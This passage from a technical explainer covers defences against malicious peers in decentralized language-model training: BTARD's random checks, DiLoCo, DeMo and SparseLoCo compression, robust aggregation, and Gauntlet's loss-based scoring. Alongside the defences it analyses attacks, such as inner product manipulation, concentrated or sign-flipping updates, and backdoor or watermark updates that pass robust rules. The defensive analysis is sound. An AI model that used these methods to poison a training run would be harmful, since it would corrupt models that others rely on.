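A validator that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation, and every peer then repeats the accused peer's calculation. They ban the accused and anyone who covered for it if the accusation is right, or the accuser if it is wrong. No vote is needed because honest peers all work from the same public data and reach the same verdict. Accusations take up everyone's time, but an attacker can make only one false accusation before the others ban it.

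A malicious validator can also approve an accomplice without checking anything. BTARD has no penalty for this. Its defence is that the attackers can't choose their validators, so they never know whether an honest peer will check them.

Some offences leave no public evidence. For instance, a peer might send its slices to everyone except one victim, who can't prove it. BTARD therefore lets any peer demand another's removal without proof, but the others then remove both peers. Attackers don't benefit from abusing this rule. If one of seven attackers among 16 peers uses it to remove an honest peer, six attackers are left among 14, and their share falls from 43.8 to 42.9 percent.

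The run can still lose a lot of computing power. Seven attackers could each get an honest peer banned along with them, leaving only two of the original 16 peers. Home connections also drop, and an honest peer that goes offline at the wrong moment fails to deliver its slice. Under this rule, the run could then lose two honest peers.

### How long an attacker lasts

In most of their tests, Gorbunov and colleagues used 16 peers, seven of them malicious, with one or two validators. With one validator, an attacker gets caught if the draw picks one of the nine honest peers as the validator (a 9/16 chance) and then picks that attacker from the other 15 peers as the target (a 1/15 chance). The combined chance is 3.75 percent per step, so an attacker who cheats at every step lasts about 27 steps on average.

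Removing all seven cheats takes longer than removing one, but not seven times as long, because a check can catch any of them. The chance of catching one is at first 7 × 3.75, or about 26 percent per step. If banned peers drop out of the draw, all seven should be gone after about 37 steps on average. Gorbunov and colleagues report that it usually took fewer than 150 steps, which is consistent with this estimate.

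Attacking less often doesn't help the attacker. One who cheats at every tenth step lasts ten times as long but still gets about 27 attacks on average, because that number depends on the odds of a check. Adding a second validator roughly halves the number of attacks.

### What the checks cost

Two validators among 16 peers use one eighth of the computing power, compared with half for BOINC's duplicated jobs. The share can be smaller in larger groups, but if the number of validators stays the same as the group grows, each attacker takes longer to catch.

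BTARD adds very little communication unless there are many thousands of peers. If the model has *d* weights and there are *n* peers, each peer sends and receives on the order of *d* + *n*² numbers per step. An ordinary all-reduce accounts for the *d*. The *n*² comes from the hashes and test results, which every peer has to receive from every other peer for every slice. With a billion weights and 100 peers, *n*² is 10,000, a negligible addition. With 10,000 peers it would be 100 million, which is noticeable, so BTARD suits groups of hundreds better than groups of many thousands.

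CenteredClip also adds time because it repeats its calculation until the result settles. In Gorbunov and colleagues' language-model test, running it on an ordinary processor lengthened each step by less than 3 percent, or less than 4 percent during an attack.

These low figures cover only what BTARD adds to ordinary all-reduce. BTARD does not shorten the exchange itself, which can take minutes per step over home connections.

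### What the proof guarantees

Gorbunov and colleagues prove how many steps BTARD needs to reach a given accuracy. They measure accuracy by the length of the true gradient, which approaches zero as the model approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it. For non-convex losses, the kind that neural networks have, the expected squared length falls to *ε*² after a number of steps of the order

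*L*Δ₀/*ε*² + *L*Δ₀*σ*²/(*nε*⁴) + *n*²*δσ*²/(*mε*²)

Here *L* limits how quickly the gradient can change, Δ₀ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, and *σ*² is the noise in a single peer's gradient. As before, *n* is the number of peers and *δ* is the malicious share, and *m* is the number of validators per step.

The first two terms are the same as for parallel training without attackers, and the third is the extra work the attackers cause. Halving *ε*, which doubles the required accuracy, multiplies the second term by 16 but the third by only 4. If the required accuracy is high enough, the attackers' term hardly matters, and Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that training is then as fast as it would be with no attackers.

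This is because the attackers can do only a limited amount of harm in total. Each can make on the order of *n*/*m* attacks before being banned, and each attack can shift the gradient by only a limited amount. Higher accuracy takes more steps, so the attacks make up a smaller part of the run. It also requires smaller steps, which reduce the effect of each attack. The corresponding bound for CenteredClip with momentum, which bans nobody, has an attackers' term of *δσ*²/*ε*⁴. That term grows as fast as the main one, so it doesn't become relatively smaller at higher accuracy.

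Of the last two terms, the attackers' term is the smaller once *ε*² is below *L*Δ₀*m*/(*n*³*δ*). This condition gets stricter as the group grows. With ten times as many peers, the same malicious share and the same number of validators, *ε*² has to be a thousand times smaller. If the number of validators also grows tenfold, *ε*² has to be a hundred times smaller.

The proof also covers a narrower case than the experiments. It requires the number of malicious peers to be at most 10 percent of *n* − *m*, which allows only one attacker among 16 peers with one validator. The tests had seven. The bound above assumes that nobody knows how many peers are attacking. For that case, the proof uses plain averages without clipping and relies on the bans and the distance check to limit the harm. If the peers knew the exact number of attackers at every step, they could set *τ* correctly, and the third term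 would improve to *nδσ*²/(*mε*²). Gorbunov and colleagues accept that this assumption is unrealistic.

The proof also assumes that extreme gradients are very rare, which is reasonable for many image classifiers but not for training language models such as BERT. Gorbunov and colleagues analyse a variant for that case, but only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Their language-model experiments used this variant, so no theorem applies to them. The evidence that BTARD works with almost half of the peers malicious therefore comes only from experiments.

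### Tests on an image classifier

The main experiments trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The seven attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then all cheated at every step until the others banned them. A malicious validator never accused anyone. Gorbunov and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

They tried seven attacks. In the first, the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, and in the second, they all sent gradients pointing in the same random direction. Both attacks also made the gradients 1,000 times larger. The third used wrong labels, and the fourth used gradients that were 1,000 steps out of date. The fifth was "a little is enough". The last two were inner product manipulation at different strengths, in which the attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −0.1 or −0.6.

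With strong clipping (*τ* = 1, which shortened almost half of the vectors in normal training), one validator was enough against every attack except "a little is enough", which required two. With weak clipping (*τ* = 10, which shortened almost none), the large, crude attacks did the most damage.

Stronger clipping makes "a little is enough" more effective because the attack was designed to move medians, and strong clipping makes CenteredClip behave more like a median. The attack affects a plain average less, because the attackers' values are not extreme and the honest ones keep their full weight. Setting *τ* as low as possible therefore doesn't make a run safe, and the run still needs the checks to remove the attackers that clipping lets through.

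The other defences, which included the original CenteredClip and two kinds of median, had the advantage of a trusted central server, but most of the attacks still defeated them. The coordinate-wise median failed to train the model even without attackers. BTARD did little harm to accuracy when every peer was honest. Compared with ordinary all-reduce, final accuracy was 0.6 percent lower with strong clipping and 0.1 percent higher with weak clipping.

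Starting the attacks at step 10,000 instead of step 1,000 made little difference. One validator was enough at either clipping strength when the attackers cheated only every tenth step, or when there were three attackers instead of seven.

Karimireddy and colleagues had found that one iteration of CenteredClip is often enough. But in BTARD with strong clipping, stopping early lowered the final accuracy, and CenteredClip needed up to 50 iterations to converge.

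### Tests on a language model

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 cloud machines with one graphics card each. Seven machines were malicious, and there was one validator. The attacks began at step 1,000 or step 5,000. Some of them raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining from the beginning would have taken. It recovered faster with strong clipping. Without attackers, BTARD's loss was at most 1.3 percent higher than with ordinary training.

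These tests left out two attacks, "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation. Both would have required the attackers to run an extra all-reduce among themselves at every step, which Gorbunov and colleagues found hard to do efficiently on separate machines. This would slow real attackers too. "A little is enough" would still have been the most informative attack to try on a language model, because it was the only one that got past a single validator in the image test, and Baruch and colleagues had shown that attackers can estimate what they need from their own data.

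The largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, with four validators. Because of the expense, each of two attacks was run only once. In one, the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients, and in the other they all sent gradients in the same random direction. The honest peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss was back on its normal curve after about 150 steps.

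That is slower than the simple odds suggest. If banned peers drop out of the draw, banning all 31 attackers should take about 50 steps. If the draw keeps picking banned peers, it should take about 120, which may explain the difference. The attack was still short compared with a training run of many thousands of steps.

### Shared data and full copies of the model

BTARD assumes that fewer than half of the peers are malicious, which is a strong assumption if anyone can join under any number of names. The basic protocol doesn't let anyone join after the start. It begins with a list of peers and can only remove them, although Gorbunov and colleagues suggest adding a trial period for newcomers.

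The peers must also train on the same public data. If their data differ, an attacker can always pretend to have unusual data, and more training won't fix the resulting error because the right answer depends on whose data count. The theorem by He and colleagues mentioned earlier gives a lower bound on this error. If *ζ*² measures how much the honest peers' average gradients differ from one another, and a share *δ* of the peers is malicious, then for any training method there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least *δζ*², up to a constant factor.

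In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), He and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the peers' vectors in small random groups before a robust rule combines the results. Groups of two halve the variance among honest results, but one attacker spoils a whole group. If 10 of 100 peers are malicious, up to 10 of the 50 groups are bad, so the attackers' share can double. For a language model trained on public text, it is simpler to give everyone the same data, as BTARD does.

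Comparing hashes works only if the validator gets exactly the same numbers as the peer it checks, so BTARD would treat small numerical differences between graphics cards as cheating. Recomputing a peer's work also takes more compute in runs that exchange pseudo-gradients.

Gorbunov and colleagues limit their study to data parallelism, so every peer needs a full copy of the model, both to train and to check others. If the model were split into stages held by different peers, something like BTARD might protect the averaging among peers that hold the same stage, but it would not detect a false activation passed from one stage to the next.

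The experiments are also small by current standards. Covenant-72B has about 4,000 times as many parameters as ALBERT-large. The language-model tests ran on machines with connections of about a gigabyte per second, roughly 80 times faster than a good home connection. The largest test used 64 machines, the most that Gorbunov and colleagues had available.

The large runs described so far took other routes. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche relied on approved peers, and Covenant-72B relies on scoring contributions.

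## Limit what any single update can do

A run can also limit the damage any one update can do, without checking the peers' work. BTARD limits updates with CenteredClip, but it also relies on random checks to remove the attackers that clipping lets through. Without checks, all the peers can use their computing power for training. The limit also applies to a newcomer's first update, before anyone has a reason to suspect the newcomer.

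Most research on limiting individual updates assumes that every peer sends a full gradient after every step. Large runs over the internet use methods such as DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo, which send far less data but make the standard limits harder to apply.

### DiLoCo: many steps per message

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In each round, every peer starts from the same weights *θ* and takes *H* steps alone. For these steps it uses AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Peer *i* ends up with weights *θ*ᵢ and sends its pseudo-gradient:

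Δᵢ = *θ* − *θ*ᵢ

The peers average their pseudo-gradients into Δ̄. They could just subtract this average from *θ*, but Douillard and colleagues got better results with an outer optimizer that has momentum *u*, a running total of past averages:

*u*(new) = *β*·*u* + Δ̄

*θ*(new) = *θ* − *α*·(Δ̄ + *β*·*u*(new))

DiLoCo used *α* = 0.7, *β* = 0.9 and *H* = 500. With eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, it reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same computation and 500 times as much communication.

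Douillard and colleagues also simulated bad connections by dropping updates at random. When each update had a 50 percent chance of being dropped, perplexity was only 2.1 percent worse. That is good evidence that DiLoCo tolerates missing updates, but they didn't test false ones.

Momentum prolongs the effect of a false update. Suppose an attacker shifts the average by a vector *a* in a single round. With the settings above, the weights move by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times *a* in that round, and later rounds bring the total to 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7 times *a*. Over 80 percent of the movement therefore comes after the attack, even if the other peers ban the attacker immediately. Honest updates will correct some of the damage, but peers that expel an attacker should probably also restore an older copy of the momentum.

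### DeMo: only the largest components

DeMo exchanges messages after every step but makes them very small. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, have each peer keep its own momentum *M* instead of sharing its gradient *G*. At every step, a peer does the following:

1. It adds the new gradient to its momentum: *M*(new) = *β*·*M* + *G*.
2. It cuts *M* into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. The transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns.
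3. It sends only the *k* largest coefficients of each block.
4. It subtracts what it sent from *M*.

The peers add up the coefficients, reverse the transform and keep only the sign of each number in the result. Every weight then moves up or down by the same small amount, the learning rate.

Whatever a peer doesn't send stays in its momentum and can build up until it is large enough to send. When Peng and colleagues didn't subtract what peers had sent from their momentum, peers kept sending the same components and the model trained worse. With *k* = 8, a model with 300 million parameters needed 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, with no loss of accuracy. With *k* = 16, a model with one billion parameters needed 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417.

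### SparseLoCo: both savings together

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined the two ideas in SparseLoCo. Each peer takes *H* steps alone, as in DiLoCo, but sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient. It stores the rest in a buffer *e*:

*s*ᵢ = *Q*(Top-*k*(*β*·*e*ᵢ + Δᵢ))

*e*ᵢ(new) = *β*·*e*ᵢ + Δᵢ − *s*ᵢ

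*θ*(new) = *θ* − *α* · (1/*n*) · Σ *s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the message, Top-*k* keeps the *k* largest entries in each chunk of the model, and *Q* rounds them to 2 bits. Keeping the unsent part for later is called error feedback.

Suppose a chunk has four entries, *k* is 1 and the pseudo-gradient is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2). Ignoring the rounding, the peer sends 0.5 and keeps (0, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2). If the next pseudo-gradient is the same and *β* is 0.95, the total becomes (0.5, 0.585, 0.195, −0.39), so the peer now sends the second entry.

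Adding Top-*k* directly to DiLoCo gave poor results. Sarfi and colleagues found that outer momentum was the problem and that error feedback could replace it. The replacement also helps against attackers, because the shared model no longer has a momentum that a false update can enter. An attacker's error-feedback buffer stays on its own machine and no longer affects training once the other peers ban the attacker.

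Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight workers. The total in the table is the message size times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Steps per exchange | Values sent | Message size | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 15 | 100% | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
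| DeMo | 1 | 0.78% | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 3.12% | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

In Covenant-72B, the largest SparseLoCo run, Lidin and colleagues had peers send only 64 values from each chunk of 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the chunk, for a total of 896 bits per chunk. Sending the full chunk at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. A complete message for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes instead of 288.

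### One message now carries many steps

A Covenant-72B peer trained for 30 steps per round and processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step, so one message sums up training on 11.8 million tokens. Catching a cheat after a few attempts is less useful when each message covers this much training. In BTARD's 16-peer tests, a cheat could expect to get roughly 27 attacks through. If those attacks were pseudo-gradients, they would affect the equivalent of 810 training steps at *H* = 30, or 13,500 at *H* = 500.

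Honest peers also drift apart while they train alone, which makes a normal update harder to define. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) bounds this drift for a simplified setting with plain gradient steps. After *H* local steps, the average squared distance between two workers is at most 2*η*²*σ*²*H*, where *η* is the size of a local step and *σ*² is the noise in a gradient. With 30 steps instead of one, the bound on the distance is about 5.5 times larger (the square root of 30).

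This drift may not help the attacker. If the true gradient hardly changed during a round, the movement that honest peers share would grow 30-fold while their random differences grew only 5.5-fold, so pseudo-gradients would agree better than single gradients do. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer rounds also pull the average away from the update that closely synchronised training would produce. Quality falls as *H* or the number of workers grows. A run's operators would therefore need to measure how well its honest updates agree before setting a sensible limit.

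### Rechecking a pseudo-gradient

A validator could still recompute a random sample of messages, using the same share of computing power as in BTARD. But each check means repeating all *H* steps, so a validator with the same hardware as the peer it checks would finish about a round late, after any false update had entered the model.

The validator would also need to know the peer's starting state. All peers share the weights, but AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, and Horoi and colleagues note that DiLoCo carries them over from round to round. SparseLoCo adds the buffer of unsent values, one per weight. For a model with 72 billion weights, each peer therefore holds 216 billion private numbers, or 864 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sending them at 100 megabits per second would take 19 hours, to check a 2-gigabyte message.

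The peer would have to commit to this private state in an earlier round, for instance by publishing a hash. Otherwise, it could invent a state that explained a false message. Alternatively, a run could reset the optimizer every round and send every update in full, so that each update depended only on the weights and the data. The run would then lose the savings from error feedback, and resetting AdamW might make the model worse.

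The validator could do less computation by checking only a few of the *H* steps, as in proof of learning, an earlier proposal for verifying training. It would then also need the peer's weights and optimizer state from the middle of the round. Small numerical differences between graphics cards are also a problem, because they can change which values are just large enough to send.

### Medians, trimmed means and a definition of robustness

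If checking is impractical, the way peers combine their updates has to do more of the work. Researchers have a precise definition of when a combining rule is robust, which Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, use in their proofs. Suppose there are *n* vectors, and up to *f* of them come from attackers. A rule *F* is (*f*, *κ*)-robust if, for every group *S* of *n* − *f* vectors,

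‖*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *x̄*‖² ≤ *κ* · (1/(*n* − *f*)) · Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖²

where *x̄* is the average of the vectors in *S* and the sum runs over *S*. The inequality has to hold for every group because nobody knows which vectors are honest. For the honest group, it means that the result can miss the honest average only in proportion to how much the honest vectors differ. The attackers' vectors can be as large as they like.

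The trimmed mean removes the *f* largest and *f* smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Suppose four honest peers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight, and an attacker sends 1,000. The plain average is 200.8. With *f* = 1, the trimmed mean drops 0.8 and 1,000 and returns 1.07, close to the honest average of 1. The median of all five values is 1.1.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector and picks the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Each vector pulls on that point with equal strength, however far away it is, so an attacker gains little by sending a larger one.

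All these rules need an honest majority. Gupta and colleagues note that no rule can have *κ* below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). With 20 peers, this lower bound is 0.125 for two attackers, 2 for eight, 4.5 for nine and infinite for ten. Trimmed means and geometric medians come within a constant factor of the bound if the aggregator first averages each vector with its nearest neighbours and the attackers make up clearly less than half of the peers.

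Differences among honest updates are the other limit on robust aggregation. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) reduce these differences by giving several devices the same portions of data. Each device computes gradients on all its portions and sends one weighted sum, so honest messages become more alike. A volunteer run with public data could do this too, but a device with three portions would do three times the work of a device with one.

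Many of the strongest rules also become impractical for large models. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) points out that they need the largest variance of the updates in any direction, which takes too much computation for a language model, so they lose their guarantees in practice. It names RandEigen as the exception. RandEigen looks for outliers in random low-dimensional projections of the updates, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents it mainly for ordinary gradient descent in federated learning.

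### When messages hardly overlap

Compression makes it much harder to choose a rule. In Covenant-72B, each message contained one sixty-fourth of the values. If 16 peers chose their entries at random, each entry would come from an average of 0.25 peers. The median, counting unsent values as zero, would be zero almost everywhere. A trimmed mean with *f* = 3 would also remove every positive entry that three or fewer peers had sent, whether or not those peers were honest.

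Ignoring the unsent values doesn't help either. If peers chose entries at random, about 89 percent of the entries that anybody sent would have just one sender, so an attacker would usually have nobody to outvote it. Real peers' largest entries probably coincide more often, because they train the same model on similar text. But if unsent values count as zero, more than half of the peers still have to send the same entry to make its median nonzero.

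The geometric median avoids this entry-by-entry problem, but its guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. With four attackers and 12 honest messages of length 1 that don't overlap, the squared length of the honest average is 1/12, or 0.083, and the spread is 0.917. The smallest possible *κ* is 4/(16 − 8) = 0.5, so the definition permits a squared error of 0.46, which means the error could be more than twice as long as the honest average.

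Gupta and colleagues solve the overlap problem by having all workers send the same entries. In their method, RoSDHB, a shared random seed picks *k* of the model's *d* entries at each step. The server keeps a momentum for each worker and combines these with a robust rule. The proof bounds the squared length of the honest peers' average gradient after *T* steps by a quantity of the order

(*d*/*k*) / (*T*(1 − *κB*²)) + *κG*² / (1 − *κB*²)

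*G* and *B* measure how much honest workers' gradients differ. If all honest workers computed the same gradient, both would be zero and the second term would disappear. Otherwise, the second term is an error that more training can't remove. The first term shows how much compression slows training. If workers send only one sixty-fourth of the entries, training can take 64 times as many steps.

The proof assumes a smooth loss, *κB*² of at most 1/7, and workers that compute exact gradients over all their data, which never happens in language-model training. In the experiments, ten honest workers trained small image classifiers alongside up to nine attackers. The largest model had 11 million parameters, and its workers sent at least a quarter of the entries. With that model, RoSDHB reached over 70 percent accuracy, compared with about 44 percent for the previous best method.

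Sending random entries may also work less well than sending the largest ones. When Sarfi and colleagues combined local training with error feedback, choosing entries at random made the model slightly worse, while choosing the largest made it substantially better. RoSDHB makes messages comparable but gives up the advantage of choosing the largest entries. Gupta and colleagues list masks that adapt during training as future work.

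Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction*, keep the largest entries. In their method, Byz-DM21, each worker smooths its gradient twice with momentum, giving *u*ᵢ. The server holds a complete running estimate *g*ᵢ for each worker, and the worker sends only a compressed correction:

*g*ᵢ(new) = *g*ᵢ + Top-*k*(*u*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)

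The server then applies the robust rule to the complete estimates, so the corrections don't have to overlap. But storing the estimates for 17 peers and 72 billion weights would take 4.9 terabytes of memory at four bytes per number. Without a trusted server, every peer that wanted to verify the result would need all the estimates.

The guarantee for Byz-DM21 holds only if fewer than half of the workers are malicious and if gradient noise and the differences among honest workers stay within limits. The bound includes an error of 32*κζ*², where *ζ*² measures those differences, that remains however long training lasts. The main test used 20 workers, eight of them malicious, to train a logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Li, Liu and Yi also tested image classification.

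Neither proof covers peers that take many AdamW steps between messages. Gupta and colleagues leave multiple local steps to future work. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) analyses many local steps with an outer optimizer, but only for peers whose data come from the same distribution, and it leaves robustness to failing peers to future work.

### What open runs used instead

Open runs have used a much simpler limit. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Templar-1B run, in which anyone could help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters using DeMo. Each of the run's 20,000 rounds combined the updates of the 15 peers with the best scores under Gauntlet, the project's scoring system. The software divided each update by its own length before adding them up, then reversed DeMo's transform and took the sign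 of the result.

Taking the sign of the combined update limits how far the weights can move in a round, but a peer that multiplied its update by a million would still decide nearly every sign. Lidin and colleagues prevented this by dividing each update by its length before combining them. They expected honest updates to have similar lengths because the peers trained on random samples of the same data, and simulations without attackers showed no loss of convergence.

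Suppose four honest updates each have a length of about 1 and an attacker's has a length of 1,000. In a plain average, the attacker contributes a vector of length 200, while the honest peers together contribute at most about 0.8. If the software scales every update to length 1 before averaging, the attacker contributes a vector of length only 0.2, but it can still choose the direction.

One attacker among five peers can reverse training even if its update is no longer than anyone else's. If the four honest updates agree perfectly and the attacker sends the exact opposite, the average is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 of an honest update, so training slows down but continues in the right direction. Real updates, however, contain a lot of noise that differs between peers. If each honest update has only 0.1 of its length in the useful direction, and the attacker puts its full length into the opposite direction,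 the average in the useful direction is (0.4 − 1)/5 = −0.12, and training moves backward.

More generally, *f* attackers among *n* peers can do this if the useful share of an honest update is below *f*/(*n* − *f*). For one attacker among 15 peers, that threshold is about 7 percent. The attacker has to estimate the useful direction, which it can do by training on extra data.

Norm scaling is therefore not robust under the definition above, for any *κ*. If all the honest peers sent the same vector *g*, a robust rule would have to return *g*. But if one of five peers is an attacker and sends *a*, norm scaling returns 0.8*g* + 0.2*a*. The limit on the attackers' influence depends on their share of the updates, so one person can gain more influence by posing as several peers.

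A limit on total length also lets an attacker concentrate its update in a few values. A Covenant-72B message has about 1.1 billion values, so if its total length is 1, a typical value is about 0.00003. An attacker could put nearly all of that length into 10,000 values of 0.01 each, more than 300 times the typical size. SparseLoCo's 2-bit format allows only four values per weight matrix, but the sender chooses them, so some could be close to zero and one large.

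Taking the sign after aggregation stops such concentrated attacks, because no weight can move by more than the learning rate. But it also makes small malicious values more powerful. If the honest values for a weight add up to 0.01 and the attacker sends −0.02, the sign flips and the weight takes a full step the wrong way. An attacker would do best to spread its effort over the many weights where the honest peers' values nearly cancel.

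A majority vote, in which each peer contributes only the sign of its value, would stop one peer from outweighing several others. Gupta and colleagues note that the guarantee for such votes assumes honest gradients all follow the same single-peaked distribution. With SparseLoCo's messages, most peers would have no vote on most weights.

Covenant-72B's software scaled updates relative to their median length and averaged them without taking signs. Taking signs would have limited how much each weight could change, so without it the software depends more on Gauntlet to reject an attack concentrated on a few weights.

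### Which attacks researchers have tried

Nobody appears to have published a test of DiLoCo-type language model pretraining with deliberate attackers. The closest controlled test is BTARD's on the 18-million-parameter ALBERT-large, where peers exchanged a full gradient at every step.

Huang, Shao and Baluta tested robust rules on federated fine-tuning of language models. Their participants tried to plant a watermark, a harmless statistical signal that shows whose data trained the model. One of the rules, RandEigen, removed watermarks made with existing methods, but their own method got one through by making each update look ordinary and pushing in a consistent direction over many rounds. Backdoors might get through the same way, although fine-tuning an existing model is in some ways easier to influence than pretraining a new one.

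Horoi and colleagues replaced DiLoCo's average with other rules, but only to improve the model. For each weight, one of these rules, TIES, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across workers and averages only the values with that sign. With eight workers and 30 local steps, its final loss was close to that of a plain average. TIES would not be a reliable defence, because an attacker could decide the sign with one enormous value and thereby exclude every honest value of the opposite sign.

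The open runs Templar-1B and Covenant-72B accepted updates from strangers and produced working models. Lidin and colleagues report that normalising updates in Templar-1B "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers". This is encouraging, but they observed it in practice rather than in a controlled comparison. The runs also used Gauntlet to choose which updates to include, so we can't tell from their success how much protection norm scaling gives by itself. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious peers.

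Some basic attacks therefore remain untested at this scale. "A little is enough" is a natural one to try, since a limit on length would hardly affect it. Researchers could also test concentrated updates, or attackers that behave honestly until late in training. These tests would not need a 72-billion-parameter model. Researchers could start by repeating Sarfi and colleagues' comparison, which used eight workers and only 163 exchanges, with attackers in place of one or two workers.

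## Score every contribution and keep only the useful ones

In the fourth defence, a validator applies a peer's update to its own copy of the model and measures whether the loss falls. It does not consider how the peer produced the update. The software accepts contributions only from peers whose updates keep improving the model.

Scoring a contribution avoids most of the obstacles to rechecking a pseudo-gradient. The validator needs only the shared weights, the peer's message and a small batch of text to run forward through the model. Small numerical differences between graphics cards hardly affect the loss.

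The Templar team, now called Covenant AI, developed Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Templar-1B and Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues argue that exact recomputation is too strict for an open run, because a peer may do better by departing from its instructions, for instance by training on more data than required or tuning its own settings. A validator that recomputed the prescribed work would treat this peer as a cheat, whereas Gauntlet pays it more. Payment is in tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain whose projects (called subnets) reward participants in a currency called TAO.

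According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, anyone who ran Templar's default code unchanged would lose their place on the network, so the successful peers were running their own modified versions.

### What the loss score measures

At the end of each round, every peer uploads its update to cloud storage that the others can read. The validator picks a few peers at random and gives each a loss score:

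LossScore(Δ, *D*) = *L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *β*Δ, *D*)

Here *θ* is the shared weights, Δ is the peer's update, *β* is a small step size, and *L* is the loss on a random batch of training text *D*. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002. A harmful update raises the loss, so its score is negative.

For a small step, the score is roughly *β* times the inner product of the update and the gradient on *D*. It therefore measures whether the update points in a useful direction, which makes it a good defence against inner product manipulation. The validator tests each update on real text instead of comparing it with other updates, so an attacker that sends −0.1 times the honest gradient gets a negative score even if most of the other peers are colluding with it.

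Researchers proposed this kind of test long before Gauntlet. *Zeno* (2018) ranks gradients by how much they are likely to lower the loss, with a penalty for large updates. *Zeno++* (2019) uses separate validation data, rejects gradients below a threshold, and saves computation by using an inner product. Gauntlet adds payments, a test for copied work, and a record of each peer's past performance.

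The record is necessary because single scores are very noisy. Lidin and colleagues set *β* below the learning rate because larger steps were more likely to produce negative scores and inconsistent rankings. Even then, a peer doing the same work could get very different scores in consecutive rounds. The ranking within a round was more reliable, and peers that processed more data usually ranked higher. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the peers it has scored, and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works somewhat like chess ratings.

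### How the validator looks for copied work

Because uploads are public, a lazy peer can download another peer's update and submit it before the deadline. The loss score can't detect the copying, because a copied update is as useful as the original. One person could also register twice and upload the same update under both names. In both cases, the run pays twice for the same work and may count it twice in the average.

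Gauntlet's answer is to assign each peer its own portion of text in every round. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text a little more than on other text. The validator therefore computes two loss scores, one on the assigned portion and one on random text, and records which is higher:

*μ*(new) = *γ*·*μ* + (1 − *γ*) · sign(LossScore(Δ, *D*assigned) − LossScore(Δ, *D*random))

The result, *μ*, is a running average that counts each win as 1 and each loss as −1, and *γ* sets how slowly it changes. A peer that trains on its portion and wins 80 percent of the comparisons ends up with a *μ* near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update comes from training on another peer's portion, so it should win only about half the time, which leaves *μ* near zero.

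This test shows only that somebody trained on the assigned text, not who did. One person with two registrations could train once on both portions and upload the result under both names. A copier might also train briefly on its own portion and add the result to a stolen update. Lidin and colleagues did not simulate a copier, so it is unclear how much training one would need to do to pass.

### From scores to a list of contributors

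Computing loss scores takes time, so the validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of peers. It checks that each update arrived within the allowed time and has the right format. Each peer also sends two values from every block of weights, and the validator compares them with its own:

SyncScore = (1/(*αN*)) · Σ |*θ*ᵢ(validator) − *θ*ᵢ(peer)|

Here *N* is the number of values sent and *α* is the learning rate. In Templar-1B every weight moved by exactly *α* in each round, so the score roughly counts how many rounds out of date the peer's copy is. The limit was 3. This is a good way to find honest peers that have fallen behind, but it does little against a malicious peer, which can report the correct weights and still send a false update.

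Each failed check multiplies *μ* by 0.75, so eight failures in a row leave about a tenth of it. The validator then combines the two long-term measures:

PeerScore = *μ* · LossRating

LossRating is the OpenSkill rating. A copier may have a high rating, but its *μ* near zero gives it a low peer score.

To set the rewards, the validator subtracts the lowest peer score from every score, squares the results and pays each peer in proportion to its squared result. If three peers score 1, 2 and 3, the squares are 0, 1 and 4, so the peers receive nothing, 20 percent and 80 percent of the rewards. Squaring is meant to make one strong peer with ten graphics cards more profitable than ten weak peers with one card each.

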